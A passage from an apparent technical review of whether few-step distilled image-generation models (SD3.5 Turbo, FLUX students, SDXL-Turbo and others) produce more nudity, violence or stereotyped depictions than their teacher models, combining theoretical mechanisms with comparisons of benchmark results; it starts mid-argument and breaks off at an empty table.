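Real guided sampling only approximates this density. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, explain that tilting a noisy distribution is different from adding noise to a tilted one. In their simplest example, where every distribution is a bell curve, the tilted density has a variance of 0.5 at ω = 3. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces a variance of 0.39, and a deterministic sampler produces 0.25, so both concentrate their output more than the formula implies. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance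 with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows the same effect in simulated clusters, where some samples at a scale of 5 also landed in regions that were improbable under the original data. The formula also treats the network's two predictions as parts of one consistent probability model. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) notes that the ratio behaves like a true class probability only when they are. The percentages in the table are therefore illustrative.

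They also do not predict amplification by distillation, because developers run the teacher with guidance too. If SD3.5 Large at a guidance scale of 3.5 made explicit images 93 percent of the time on some prompt, a student that had learned to reproduce those guided images would make them at the same rate. The prediction is therefore that a student trained to reproduce the teacher's usual guided output inherits its rate of explicit images. The student's rate would be higher only in comparison with the unguided teacher, which few people use.

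A real gap could arise if the student's guidance is stronger than the teacher's. The guidance scale used to train SD3.5 Turbo is undisclosed. Ziv and Sharif ran their FLUX student at a scale of 5, which is within the recommended range for that type of student, and its teacher at 3.5. In the idealised example, that difference alone would raise the share of explicit outputs from 93 to 99 percent on the first prompt and lower it from 0.8 to 0.3 percent on the second.

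Distribution matching is a special case. *Decoupled DMD* (2025), from researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, points out that developers usually apply guidance to the teacher's score but not to the critic's. The direction in which training moves the student's pictures then has two parts:

s_guided − s_critic = (s_prompted − s_critic) + (ω − 1) · (s_prompted − s_unprompted)

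The first part disappears once the student matches the unguided teacher. The second does not depend on the critic and keeps pushing the student towards whatever the prompt makes more likely. The two balance when the critic's score equals the guided score. In general, no student can achieve this at every noise level, because the guided scores at different noise levels do not all come from adding noise to a single distribution. The student is therefore not trained to copy the images that the guided teacher makes, and the theory doesn't determine whether its unsafe rate will be above or below the guided teacher's.

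The second part appears to contribute most to the student's ability to make good images in few steps. When the researchers trained students with it alone, the images were good and resembled those from the full loss, until the colours oversaturated and training collapsed. Training with the first part alone gave much worse images, but adding it to the second part kept training stable. The researchers did not measure unsafe content.

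### Mode-seeking

A teacher's images for one prompt often fall into several clusters, called modes, such as clothed and nude versions of a figure. A student that cannot reproduce all of them has to give some up, and the divergence influences which ones. KL divergence has two versions:

forward KL = Σ p_T(x) · log(p_T(x) / p_S(x))

reverse KL = Σ p_S(x) · log(p_S(x) / p_T(x))

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Forward KL averages over the teacher's images, so it becomes very large if the student omits something that the teacher makes. Reverse KL, which standard DMD minimises, averages over the student's images. It heavily penalises images that the teacher would hardly ever make but only lightly penalises omissions, which makes it mode-seeking.

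If a student can represent only one of its teacher's modes, minimising the reverse KL leaves it with the more common one. For example, if 70 percent of a teacher's images for a prompt show clothed people and 30 percent are explicit, the reverse KL is log(1/0.7) = 0.36 for a student that makes only clothed images and log(1/0.3) = 1.20 for one that makes only explicit images. Training therefore produces the clothed-only student, and the unsafe rate drops from 30 percent to zero. If the teacher's images are 40 percent clothed and 60 percent explicit, the values are 0.92 and 0.51, so the student makes only explicit images and the unsafe rate rises from 60 to 100 percent.

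If a test contained equal numbers of these two types of prompt, the average unsafe rate would rise from 45 to 50 percent. Unsafe@5 would fall from 91 to 50 percent, because repeated attempts would no longer produce explicit output from a prompt that had lost its explicit mode.

Forward KL, by contrast, is infinite if the student makes only one of the teacher's two kinds of image, so a student with a single adjustable mode widens it to cover both. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on language models, illustrates this contrast with a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student. An image generator with a mode that wide would also produce implausible images between the two kinds.

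Reverse KL leads to collapse only when combined with another cause, such as limited capacity or an error in training. A student that could hold both modes would minimize the loss by matching the teacher's proportions. In the *PDMD* toy problem, the cause was a slow critic, and when Wang and colleagues filtered out part of its error, the number of collapsed runs fell from 14 of 20 to 3. When collapse happens this way, the larger mode is not guaranteed to survive. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), which deals with video students, explains why a lost mode tends to stay lost. The loss is computed only on what the student generates, so a missing mode provides no training signal.

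Some distribution-matching students use divergences other than reverse KL. Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025), in *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, show that for a family of divergences, the training signal is the difference between the teacher's and student's scores, multiplied by a weight that depends on r = p_T/p_S. The weight is 1 for reverse KL, r for forward KL and r/(1 + r) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between them. Forward KL therefore puts more weight on images that the student makes too rarely, but its training signal is noisier. Jensen–Shannon gave the best results on text-to-image generation. *DistillAlign* (2026) lists several other image and video methods that add terms to preserve modes, so the label "distribution matching" is not enough to predict collapse.

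In practice, students do concentrate their output, at least on harmless prompts. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated 256 images per prompt from five students and their teachers and scored how well the images matched the prompt. Every student scored higher than its teacher when images were judged one at a time, but the teacher scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons when only the best of many attempts counted. On three prompts that SD3.5 Large and its student SD3.5 Turbo both always got right, the teacher's images varied 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as the student's.

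To isolate the cause, they distilled FLUX Dev into four-step students on the same million images and changed only the loss. The students trained with DMD2 or adversarial distillation did better than the teacher with few attempts but worse with many. The student trained with MeanFlow, a method related to consistency distillation, did better than the teacher at every number of attempts. Strong guidance worsened the DMD2 student's decline, but the decline also occurred at a guidance scale of 1. *1.x-Distill* (2026) attributes more of the problem to guidance, particularly in the noisiest steps, and turns it off there to preserve variety.

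Compared with the teacher, the DMD2 and adversarial students also had more prompts that they nearly always got right and more that they never got right, as in the one-mode example. If the same happens with nudity, some prompts will come to produce explicit output almost every time and others almost never, though Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test this.

### Limited capacity and rare images

Even when a student is as large as its teacher, it has to do in one or a few evaluations what the teacher does over dozens. If the student can't represent everything, a loss that averages over images will tend to sacrifice the rare ones. On ordinary prompts explicit images are rare, so this would predict attenuation. On sexual prompts the clothed images may be the rare ones, and losing them would raise the unsafe rate. (Near-copies of particular training images are rare too, but Jiang and Zou's theory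 of memorisation treats them separately.)

This argument is a conjecture, and two findings complicate it. Li and colleagues found that their one-step MNIST student copied the teacher's digits more closely when those digits were far from most of the training data. They suggest that a student has less freedom to rearrange images at the edge of a distribution than in the middle. Distillation therefore does not always lose unusual images first, although the experiment measured how closely individual digits matched, not how often the student made unusual ones.

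The second finding concerns network depth. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025, *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*) trained models of different depths on CelebA, a set of face photographs of which 58 percent show women. Deeper models generated women's faces more often than they appear in the data, by a reported 12.8 percentage points. In a similar test on digits, a shallow network with about as many parameters as the deepest one behaved like a small shallow network, so depth seems to matter more than size. If so, a student with fewer layers than its teacher might preserve minorities better, the opposite of what the capacity argument suggests. But Hakemi and colleagues compared models with their training data and did not distil any.

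### Fewer chances to correct an early choice

A full-step model settles the layout of a picture gradually and can change it after the early steps. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, showed this by computing, at each step, the final image that would result if the model's current prediction did not change. For the prompt "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa", SDXL began to form a cat's face, which disappeared in later steps. Across prompts from a standard caption set, SDXL needed about 30 percent of its steps to fix the structure of an image, while its few-step students had largely fixed it after one step.

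The effect on harmful content depends on how the later steps would have changed the first step's layout. Suppose the first step produces an explicit layout 40 percent of the time, and the student keeps that layout. If the teacher's later steps turn half of the explicit layouts into harmless images and 5 percent of the harmless layouts into explicit ones, the teacher's final rate is 23 percent, compared with the student's 40 percent. If they instead turn a tenth of the explicit layouts harmless and a fifth of the harmless layouts explicit, the teacher's final rate is 48 percent, and the student's is still 40 percent. Ziv and Sharif's finding that undistilled models usually produce somewhat more nudity with fewer steps fits the first case.

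A well-trained student could avoid the problem of early commitment entirely. It can be trained to match the teacher's finished image, which already includes all the corrections, so early commitment matters only to the extent that the student fails to learn those corrections.

Gandikota and Bau tested how much the first step matters by having the teacher take it and the student finish the image. With a DMD2 student of SDXL, this improved FID from 15.52 to 10.79, better than the teacher's 12.74, and took no longer than using the student alone. The same procedure could show whether the first step also accounts for a difference in how often the teacher and student produce unsafe images. The teacher would have to use the guidance the student was trained to reproduce, because otherwise a change in the unsafe rate could come from the guidance instead of the first step.

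*Decoupled DMD* tentatively explains how guidance and early choices may be connected. Details depend on the layout, so a model can't predict both at once while the layout is undecided. Training the student to reproduce the effect of guidance may replace that choice with a fixed preference, which lets the student generate both layout and details in one pass. If so, the student's early choices would consistently match what guidance makes more likely for that prompt.

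### Prompts and images used in distillation

A training loss is an average over the prompts and images the developer supplies. If the prompts include no requests for explicit content, two students can have the same loss but produce unsafe output at very different rates, because training never measures how they respond to such requests. Their responses will depend largely on the weights they copied from the teacher.

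Those weights seem to keep most of what the teacher learned. Gandikota and Bau found that small add-on networks, each controlling a single attribute in SDXL, still worked when attached to four of its students without retraining. An add-on for age, for example, changed a text-match score by 20 percent in SDXL and by 18 to 27 percent in the students. Add-ons trained on students also worked on the teacher. All the attributes they tested were harmless, such as smiles and watercolour style, so it is an extrapolation to say that nudity survives in the same way. If it does, that would explain why Ziv and Sharif's FLUX student could still produce nudity even though they had removed images with a high explicit-content score from its distillation data.

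Copying the teacher's weights does not guarantee that the student inherits its behavior either, because training on one kind of prompt also changes the model's response to others. Ziv and Sharif note that neither latent adversarial nor shortcut distillation directly trains the prediction for an empty prompt, but that this prediction can still change because it shares all its weights with the prompted one. Friedrich and colleagues' models became less safe after fine-tuning on entirely safe images, which shows that such side effects can be large.

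When a method also trains the student on real images, those images become part of the target. Yu and colleagues prove that each of their two discriminators, if perfectly trained, supplies the distribution-matching signal for its own target, either the teacher's samples or the real data. With equal weights, the student is then minimising the sum of two reverse KL divergences. At any one noise level, the minimum is the normalised geometric mean of the two target distributions:

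p_S(x) ∝ √(p_T(x) · p_R(x))

where p_R is the distribution of real images. If 30 percent of the teacher's images for a prompt are explicit but only 5 percent of the real images with matching captions are, the student's share would be about 13 percent, treating images as simply explicit or not. Cleaner real images should therefore lower the unsafe rate, and more explicit ones should raise it. This applies only to prompts that resemble the captions in the distillation data.

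### Predictions and possible tests

| Mechanism | Predicted direction | Basis | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | Inheritance | Derived | Gap between student and teacher shrinks as the student matches the teacher's distribution more closely |
| Same guidance as the teacher | Inheritance | Derived for students that reproduce guided samples; not for DMD with a guided score | Gap disappears when both models use the same scale |
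| Stronger guidance than the teacher's | Amplification on prompts that favour harm, attenuation on others | Derived for the tilted density, which real samplers only approximate (Bradley and Nakkiran) | Raising the teacher's scale reproduces the student's rate |
| Mode-seeking | Rates on individual prompts move towards 0 or 100% | Derived for a one-mode student; Wang, Wu and colleagues measured a similar pattern on harmless prompts | Many images per prompt show more rates near the extremes, and the teacher overtakes the student as attempts increase |
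| Limited capacity | Attenuation where harm is rare, amplification where it is common | Conjecture from the general theory; Li and colleagues' results partly conflict with it | Changing only the student's size changes the gap |
| Early commitment | Either | Gandikota and Bau measured the commitment; its effect on harm is conjecture | Letting the teacher take the first step, with matched guidance, closes the gap |
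| No harmful prompts in distillation | Inheritance through copied weights, with side effects in either direction | The loss provably leaves the rate open; that copied weights preserve harm is conjecture, extending Gandikota and Bau | Two students distilled with and without explicit prompts have similar rates |
| Real images as a second target | Towards the rate in the real images | Derived from Yu and colleagues' proof, for ideal discriminators | Changing only the explicit share of the real images moves the student's rate |

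## Students compared with their teachers on nudity and violence

Developers sometimes assume, without measuring, that a student inherits its teacher's risks. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026), which presents a method for making four-step students, argues that the risks are "largely inherited" from the teacher "rather than amplified" because the method adds no new training data or capabilities. Ziv and Sharif's *Haste Makes Waste?* tests this assumption most directly. In both pairs it compared, the student produced more nudity than its teacher, but the student produced more violence in one pair and less in the other. The results of three other studies that included a known teacher and its student also conflict.

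### Nudity in two pairs

In the first pair, Stability AI made the student, SD3.5 Turbo, from SD3.5 Large by adversarial diffusion distillation. In the second, Ziv and Sharif made the student, FLUX SCFM, from FLUX Dev by shortcut consistency distillation. FLUX SCFM is FLUX Dev with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, attached to its attention and feed-forward layers. The two distillation methods are very different, so a result that holds for both students is unlikely to be specific to adversarial training.

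Each model used its recommended settings to make five images for each of the 1,000 sexual prompts from NSFW-56k. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion safety checker rated all the images.

| Model | Steps | Guidance | NudeNet | NudeNet, Unsafe@5 | Safety checker | Safety checker, Unsafe@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 3.5 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | Baked in | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
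| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 50 | 3.5 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 5 | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |

Both students had higher rates than their teachers on all four measures. With NudeNet, Turbo's unsafe rate was 8.0 percentage points higher than its teacher's, a relative increase of a third, and FLUX SCFM's was 7.2 points higher, a relative increase of 28 percent. With the safety checker, the gaps were larger in percentage points but smaller in relative terms, because it flagged more than half of the teachers' images.

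The paper gives no margins of error, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. Even if the five images for each prompt counted as a single observation, the standard error of each NudeNet gap would be only about two points.

Unsafe@5 rose proportionally less than the unsafe rate. Turbo's unsafe rate was 33 percent higher than its teacher's, but only 12 percent more prompts led to at least one flagged image. On prompts with at least one flagged image, NudeNet flagged an average of 2.3 images in five for SD3.5 Large and 2.8 for Turbo, compared with 2.3 and 2.6 for the FLUX teacher and student. Turbo's nudity therefore seems somewhat more concentrated on certain prompts, as expected from mode-seeking, but the evidence is weak because a uniform increase in risk would also raise these averages. Mode-seeking should also lead to the teacher overtaking the student after enough attempts, and neither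 teacher had done so after five.

Ziv and Sharif also scored each SD3.5 image by its highest similarity to any of the safety checker's unsafe concepts. Turbo generated 77 percent of the images that scored above 0.25. So Turbo's extra flagged images were not all borderline cases, although a high similarity score does not necessarily mean a more explicit picture.

Better image quality does not explain the amplification. On HPSv2, a benchmark that predicts which images people will prefer, both students scored slightly below their teachers on harmless prompts. The SD3.5 student scored 0.287 and its teacher 0.291, while the FLUX student scored 0.278 and its teacher 0.294.

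The result applies to prompts that openly ask for sexual content. On the milder I2P prompts, NudeNet flagged 4.5 percent of Turbo's images and 6.3 percent of FLUX SCFM's, but the paper has no I2P figures for the teachers. It therefore does not show whether distillation makes a model more likely to produce nudity that the user did not clearly request.

### The exception of FLUX Schnell

FLUX Schnell produced slightly less nudity than FLUX Dev. NudeNet flagged 23.5 percent of Schnell's images and 25.6 percent of Dev's, and the safety checker flagged 56.2 percent of Schnell's and 61.1 percent of Dev's. Both of Schnell's Unsafe@5 figures were also lower.

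Ziv and Sharif reasonably left Schnell out of their main comparison because its teacher is undisclosed. Schnell would be a case of amplification if its teacher had a NudeNet rate of 18 percent, but of attenuation if that rate was 30 percent. Without Schnell, however, the paper's conclusion rests on only two pairs, one of which the researchers made themselves.

Running in four steps does not by itself determine how much nudity a model produces. Schnell and FLUX SCFM both take four steps, but their NudeNet rates differ by 9.3 points. That gap is larger than the gap between either student in the main comparison and its teacher.

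### Fewer steps without distillation

Taking fewer steps might increase nudity even without distillation. To test this, Ziv and Sharif reran both teachers with only 16 steps, which is still enough for them to make coherent images.

| Model | Steps | NudeNet | NudeNet, Unsafe@5 | Safety checker | Safety checker, Unsafe@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
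| SD3.5 Large | 16 | 24.9% | 53.9% | 55.7% | 83.7% |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX Dev | 16 | 28.1% | 58.9% | 61.2% | 84.2% |

Seven of the eight comparisons show an increase, but most are small. The NudeNet rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for SD3.5 Large, which could be due to chance, and by 2.5 points for FLUX Dev. The paper reports an average relative increase of about 10 percent, but this average includes two models that had undergone concept erasure. For the two models without concept erasure, the relative increases were 2.5 and 9.6 percent.

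As measured by NudeNet, cutting the teachers' steps to 16 reproduced less than a tenth of the gap between SD3.5 Large and Turbo, and about a third of the gap between FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM. As measured by the safety checker, it reproduced about an eighth of the SD3.5 gap and almost none of the FLUX gap. These fractions probably understate the effect of step count, because the students take only four steps and the effect may grow quickly below 16. Running the teachers with four steps would not resolve this, because they do not make coherent images with so few.

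A second experiment covered a wider range of step counts but used only one prompt, a suggestive request for a photo of a woman. For each model and step count, the researchers made 200 images from the same set of noise samples and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to the word "nudity". FLUX Dev's average similarity rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at eight steps. SD3.5 Turbo's rose from 0.231 at eight steps to 0.248 at one step.

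The effect is in the same direction as in the other experiment, and the Turbo result suggests that users of a student might reduce nudity a little by letting it take more steps. But a 9 percent rise in similarity doesn't mean that the number of nude images rose by 9 percent. Eight steps is also well below the 16 that the researchers chose for coherent images, so part of the change for FLUX Dev may come from degraded pictures. Ziv and Sharif call step count a "hidden safety knob", which describes the direction fairly, but their figures suggest that replacing a teacher with its student matters considerably more than moderately reducing the teacher's steps.

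### Violence

Ziv and Sharif do not compare students with teachers on violence, so the comparison below combines two tables from their appendix. The table on step counts gives the teachers' rates, and the table on concept erasure gives the students' rates. Both use the same violent prompts and the same detector, Q16 with a threshold of 0.9.

| Pair | Teacher, Q16 | Student, Q16 | Teacher, Unsafe@5 | Student, Unsafe@5 |
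|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large and Turbo | 62.3% | 56.4% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM | 54.6% | 59.7% | 76.9% | 78.9% |

Turbo's violence rate is 5.9 points lower than its teacher's, but its nudity rate is higher. FLUX SCFM has higher rates of both than its teacher. Schnell's violence rate, 59.7 percent, is higher than FLUX Dev's, but its nudity rate is lower.

The opposite results for Turbo are evidence against the idea that distillation makes all harmful content more common. Step count alone doesn't explain them either. When SD3.5 Large took 16 steps instead of 28, its violence rate rose from 62.3 to 64.2 percent, so if only step count mattered, Turbo's rate should have been higher than its teacher's. Something else in how Stability AI trained Turbo must have lowered the rate, unless Q16 responds differently to the look of Turbo's images.

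The choice of prompts may explain some of Turbo's lower rate. They come from a benchmark that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. The team generated images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and a FLUX model, and people discarded the prompts whose images did not show the intended harm. The remaining prompts therefore provoke violence from full-step models closely related to the teachers. A student could score lower on them simply because it produces violent images for different prompts. This makes the FLUX student's higher rate more notable.

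Q16 also seems to miss a good deal of violence at this threshold. Zhang and colleagues concluded that existing detectors could not recognise all of their categories, so they built one that checks each image for the specific harm its prompt describes. With two images per prompt, they found weapons and fighting on 95 percent of the relevant prompts for Stable Diffusion 3 and 94 percent for FLUX, and bloody content on 93 and 86 percent. Q16 detected violence on only 77 to 80 percent of prompts for FLUX Dev and SD3.5 Large, even with five images per prompt. The difference between Stable Diffusion versions is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

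A detector that misses many images can still rank models correctly. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared Q16's violence scores with those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, across many models and settings, and found a correlation of 0.943. This supports using Q16 to tell a much safer model from a less safe one. It gives weaker support for relying on differences of five or six points, because Q16 can misrank models with similar scores even when the correlation across a wide range of scores is high.

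### What changed between teacher and student

The nudity comparison shows what happens when someone replaces the teacher with the student and uses each as its developers recommend. It is less informative about the cause of any difference between them, because the student's weights, number of steps and often guidance all differ from the teacher's.

The FLUX pair is hard to compare mainly because the student ran at a guidance scale of 5 and its teacher at 3.5. That difference alone should raise the student's share of explicit images on sexual prompts. The paper reports no run of FLUX Dev at 5, or of FLUX SCFM at 3.5, which is below the student's recommended range of 4.5 to 6.

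Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the difference in guidance scale matters. Ziv and Sharif added noise to real images and measured how far the word "nudity" moved each model's prediction from its prediction for an empty prompt. For FLUX Dev, the average shift was 17.8 at a guidance scale of 1 and 64.1 at 3.5. For FLUX SCFM, it was 18.6 at a scale of 1 and 90.2 at 5. When both models used the same scale, the shifts were nearly the same size. At the settings used to measure unsafe rates, therefore, the word moved the student's prediction about 1.4 times as far as the teacher's, mostly because of the student's higher guidance scale. This makes it plausible that a large part of the 7.2-point gap would disappear at equal guidance, but the experiment cannot show how much because it did not measure finished images.

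The same experiment gives less reason to attribute the SD3.5 gap to guidance. Turbo's training guidance is undisclosed, so nobody can match it exactly. Turbo's shift for "nudity" was 1.2 to 3.9 times as large as that of SD3.5 Large without guidance, depending on the amount of noise. In normal use, SD3.5 Large's guidance scale of 3.5 multiplies its shift by 3.5, so Turbo's response does not look stronger overall than its guided teacher's. This is a rough check, because distillation also changed Turbo's prediction for the empty prompt, and the direction of the shift differed considerably between the two models.

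Explicit images in the distillation data probably did not cause the FLUX student's higher rate. The researchers distilled it on LAION-POP after removing every image that LAION's own explicit-content score rated 0.2 or higher, which left more than 90 percent of the images. An automatic score can miss some explicit pictures, but shortcut consistency uses the images only as starting points. The amplification must therefore come mainly from what FLUX Dev had already learned, together with the changes in training, steps and guidance. This reasoning does not apply to Turbo, because Stability AI chose its training images and adversarial distillation trains the student to match real images.

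No person rated the images, and one of the two nudity detectors, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, did worse in a later test than in the evidence that Ziv and Sharif cite. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), Leng, Chu and colleagues had two people label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, and the checker agreed with only 59 percent of the final labels. Its agreement on nudity alone may be better, because some of those images came from prompts about violence, hate or politics, which the checker does not look for. The other detector, NudeNet, works differently and found gaps in the same direction, so the amplification doesn't depend on the safety checker.

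The programme committee of the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which reviewed the paper, found the FLUX pair especially convincing because its teacher is known. The committee raised two concerns, both about the paper's new erasure method, and did not mention the difference in guidance. The SD3.5 pair is arguably better evidence that distillation amplifies nudity, because its teacher is also known and its gap is slightly larger, with no sign of stronger guidance.

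### Stable Diffusion XL and its students

The largest reported gaps come from an earlier benchmark, *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tested SDXL and two of its students, SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning, along with other image generators. Stability AI made SDXL-Turbo by adversarial diffusion distillation, while SDXL-Lightning combines progressive and adversarial distillation. The benchmark has about 300 prompts for each type of harm. The table shows unsafe rates, calculated from the benchmark's safety rates.

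| Type of prompt | SDXL (teacher) | SDXL-Turbo | SDXL-Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 21.8% | 49.8% | 40.8% |
| Violence | 17.5% | 53.3% | 39.3% |
| Disturbing | 32.3% | 56.4% | 48.9% |
| Illegal activity | 6.4% | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Humiliation | 13.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Hate | 0.8% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

Both students produce harmful content at higher rates than their teachers in every category. SDXL-Turbo's rate is more than twice its teacher's for sexual content and three times its teacher's for violence. With about 300 prompts per category, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

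The detector is also a strength of the study. Li, Shi and colleagues trained it on human-labelled images, including some from SDXL and both students, so its training covered the look of each model's pictures. It was much better at identifying sexual content than violence. On their own test images, its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.93 for sexual content and 0.74 for violence.

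The teacher's figures are open to doubt, however. Averaged over the six categories, SDXL was far safer than every other model in *T2ISafety*, including several that were not distilled from it. Its violence rate was 17.5 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues, SDXL produced weapons and fighting about as often as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did (on 83 percent of prompts, compared with 85 percent) and bloody content more often (82 percent, compared with 68 percent). The two benchmarks use different prompts and detectors, so the results could both be correct. But if something about the prompts or settings in *T2ISafety* made SDXL look unusually safe, it would have exaggerated the gap between SDXL and both students.

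Li, Shi and colleagues were comparing generators in general, not testing distillation, and they do not report the number of steps or the guidance scale for each model. Their tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, they rated 39 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images safe on sexual prompts in one table and 28 percent in another. The direction of the SDXL result is probably reliable for sexual content, where it matches Ziv and Sharif's finding, but its size is much less certain.

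### Other tests of SD3.5 Turbo

Two further studies compared SD3.5 Large with its student, Turbo, on prompts that mix several kinds of harm, and neither found Turbo clearly less safe. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used language models to write unsafe image descriptions from a list of keywords. Turbo scored slightly better on safety, with 53 to SD3.5 Large's 47.

Leng and colleagues used 1,184 prompts covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, and generated ten images for each. Their main detector was OpenAI's Moderation API, which had matched 89 percent of the human labels in their check. They ran it both alone and after a separate filter, counting any image the filter blocked as safe. As a second measure, they ran the Unsafe Diffusion classifier without the filter. It had matched 74 percent of the human labels.

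| Source of prompts | Number | Moderation API after filter: Large | Moderation API after filter: Turbo | Unsafe Diffusion: Large | Unsafe Diffusion: Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 220 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Lexica, an image-sharing site | 404 | 7.3% | 3.4% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| 4chan, an anonymous forum | 500 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Short template | 30 | 27.7% | 20.3% | 41.0% | 43.0% |
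| Longer template | 30 | 19.0% | 15.0% | 38.3% | 33.7% |

Turbo had lower rates than its teacher on all five sets with the Moderation API and the filter, but higher rates on three of the five with Unsafe Diffusion. Weighted by the number of prompts, Turbo's rate was 3.0 percent compared with its teacher's 5.4 with the first method, and 13.4 percent compared with 10.9 with the second. The filter may help explain the first result if it blocked more of Turbo's explicit images than its teacher's. Without the filter, Turbo still had a lower rate with the Moderation API on the longer template prompts, 20 percent compared with 28, but there were only 30 prompts, so that difference could be due to chance.

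Failed images affect these comparisons too. In a separate test with 50 of the 4chan prompts, which are often slangy and hard to interpret, 80 percent of SD3.5 Large's images and 66 percent of Turbo's failed, showing meaningless patches or just words from the prompt. The Moderation API rated almost all such images safe. A student that produces fewer failed images can therefore have a higher unsafe rate because more of its images are recognisable. This may partly explain Turbo's higher rate on 4chan prompts with Unsafe Diffusion.

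The results for mixed prompts do not necessarily conflict with the amplification of nudity that Ziv and Sharif found in the same pair. Their prompts were all sexual and mostly direct, and they found that Turbo produced less violence than its teacher. A test that mixes sexual and violent prompts could therefore find little change, or even an overall decrease in harmful content, in a student that produces more nudity than its teacher. Leng and colleagues report their scores by prompt source, not by type of harm, so their figures cannot show whether this happened.

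## Students compared with their teachers on social stereotypes

*BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested SDXL and three of its students for social stereotypes. The students were SDXL-Lightning, SDXL-Turbo and LCM-SDXL, which was made by consistency distillation. All three scored worse than SDXL. The drop was clearest for race and for how often the students drew the kind of person the prompt specified. Scores for sex barely changed, and errors in the published totals make the overall gap look larger than it was.

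### How the benchmark works

*BIGbench* has 47,040 prompts, built from 179 occupations, 11 social relations (such as teacher and student) and 12 pairs of opposite characteristics (such as rich and poor). An implicit prompt, such as "a nurse", doesn't specify the person's sex, race or age. An explicit prompt, such as "an African nurse", specifies one of them. Explicit prompts cover two sexes, four races (White, Black, East Asian and South Asian) and three age bands, so there are about nine of them for every implicit prompt. Each model made eight images per prompt, or about 376,000 images.

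A vision-language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 195,028 photographs of faces, then labelled the most prominent person in each image. On 1,000 generated images, its labels matched the consensus of ten human annotators 100 percent of the time for sex, 98.6 percent for race and 95.2 percent for age.

The implicit score compares the shares of each group in the images, p, with the shares in a reference population, q:

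S = ½ · (1 + p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖))

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares. Luo and colleagues report the score multiplied by 100, and a higher score means less bias. (The caption of their summary table has this reversed, but the rest of the paper contradicts the caption.) Shares cannot be negative, so the score never falls below 50, and large distortions lower it only a little. If half the people in an occupation are women and a model draws only men, it still scores 85 for sex.

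The explicit score is the percentage of images that show the group the prompt asked for. A third measure, the manifestation factor, uses pairs of favourable and unfavourable prompts, such as "rich" and "poor". It starts at 50 and falls if the model over-represents the same group for both prompts, which Luo and colleagues call ignorance. It rises if the model over-represents a group for one prompt and under-represents it for the other, which they call discrimination.

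| Model | Steps | Guidance | Implicit score | Explicit score | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (teacher) | 20 | 7 | 89.32 | 92.53 | 62.51 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 4 | 1 | 85.76 | 87.33 | 65.73 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 4 | 1 | 87.81 | 88.99 | 62.60 |
| LCM-SDXL | 4 | 1 | 86.87 | 88.90 | 62.84 |

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the benchmark, describes this result as "bias amplification". But it reports the same implicit scores and manifestation factors as the first paper for all four models, so it is not an independent replication.

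### Requests for a particular group

The gap is larger on the explicit scores. SDXL failed to draw the requested group in 7.5 percent of images, and the students failed in 11.0 to 12.7 percent. On occupations, the students failed in 7.7 to 9.4 percent of images, at least twice SDXL's rate of 3.6 percent. Luo and colleagues sort the occupations into 15 categories, and the students scored below SDXL in 44 of the 45 comparisons.

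This could be a general weakness in following prompts, because the score counts every error equally. Drawing a male nurse as a woman counts the same as drawing a female nurse as a man, though only the first fits the stereotype. The clearest stereotype in the explicit results appeared in students and teachers alike. Every model failed on "one East Asian husband with one White wife", while most could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife.

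Li, Shi and colleagues found that SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning produced much more sexual and violent content than SDXL when prompted for it. Yet both students had lower explicit scores than SDXL, meaning they followed requests for a particular race, sex or age less closely, so distillation does not simply make a model follow every request more closely. The benchmark offers no other evidence on sexual or violent content because none of its prompts ask for any, so a student could match the reference population perfectly and still have a higher unsafe rate than its teacher.

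### The implicit gap is mostly about race

Separate scores for sex, race and age show where the students fell behind. These are the implicit scores for occupations:

| Attribute | SDXL | Lightning | Turbo | LCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
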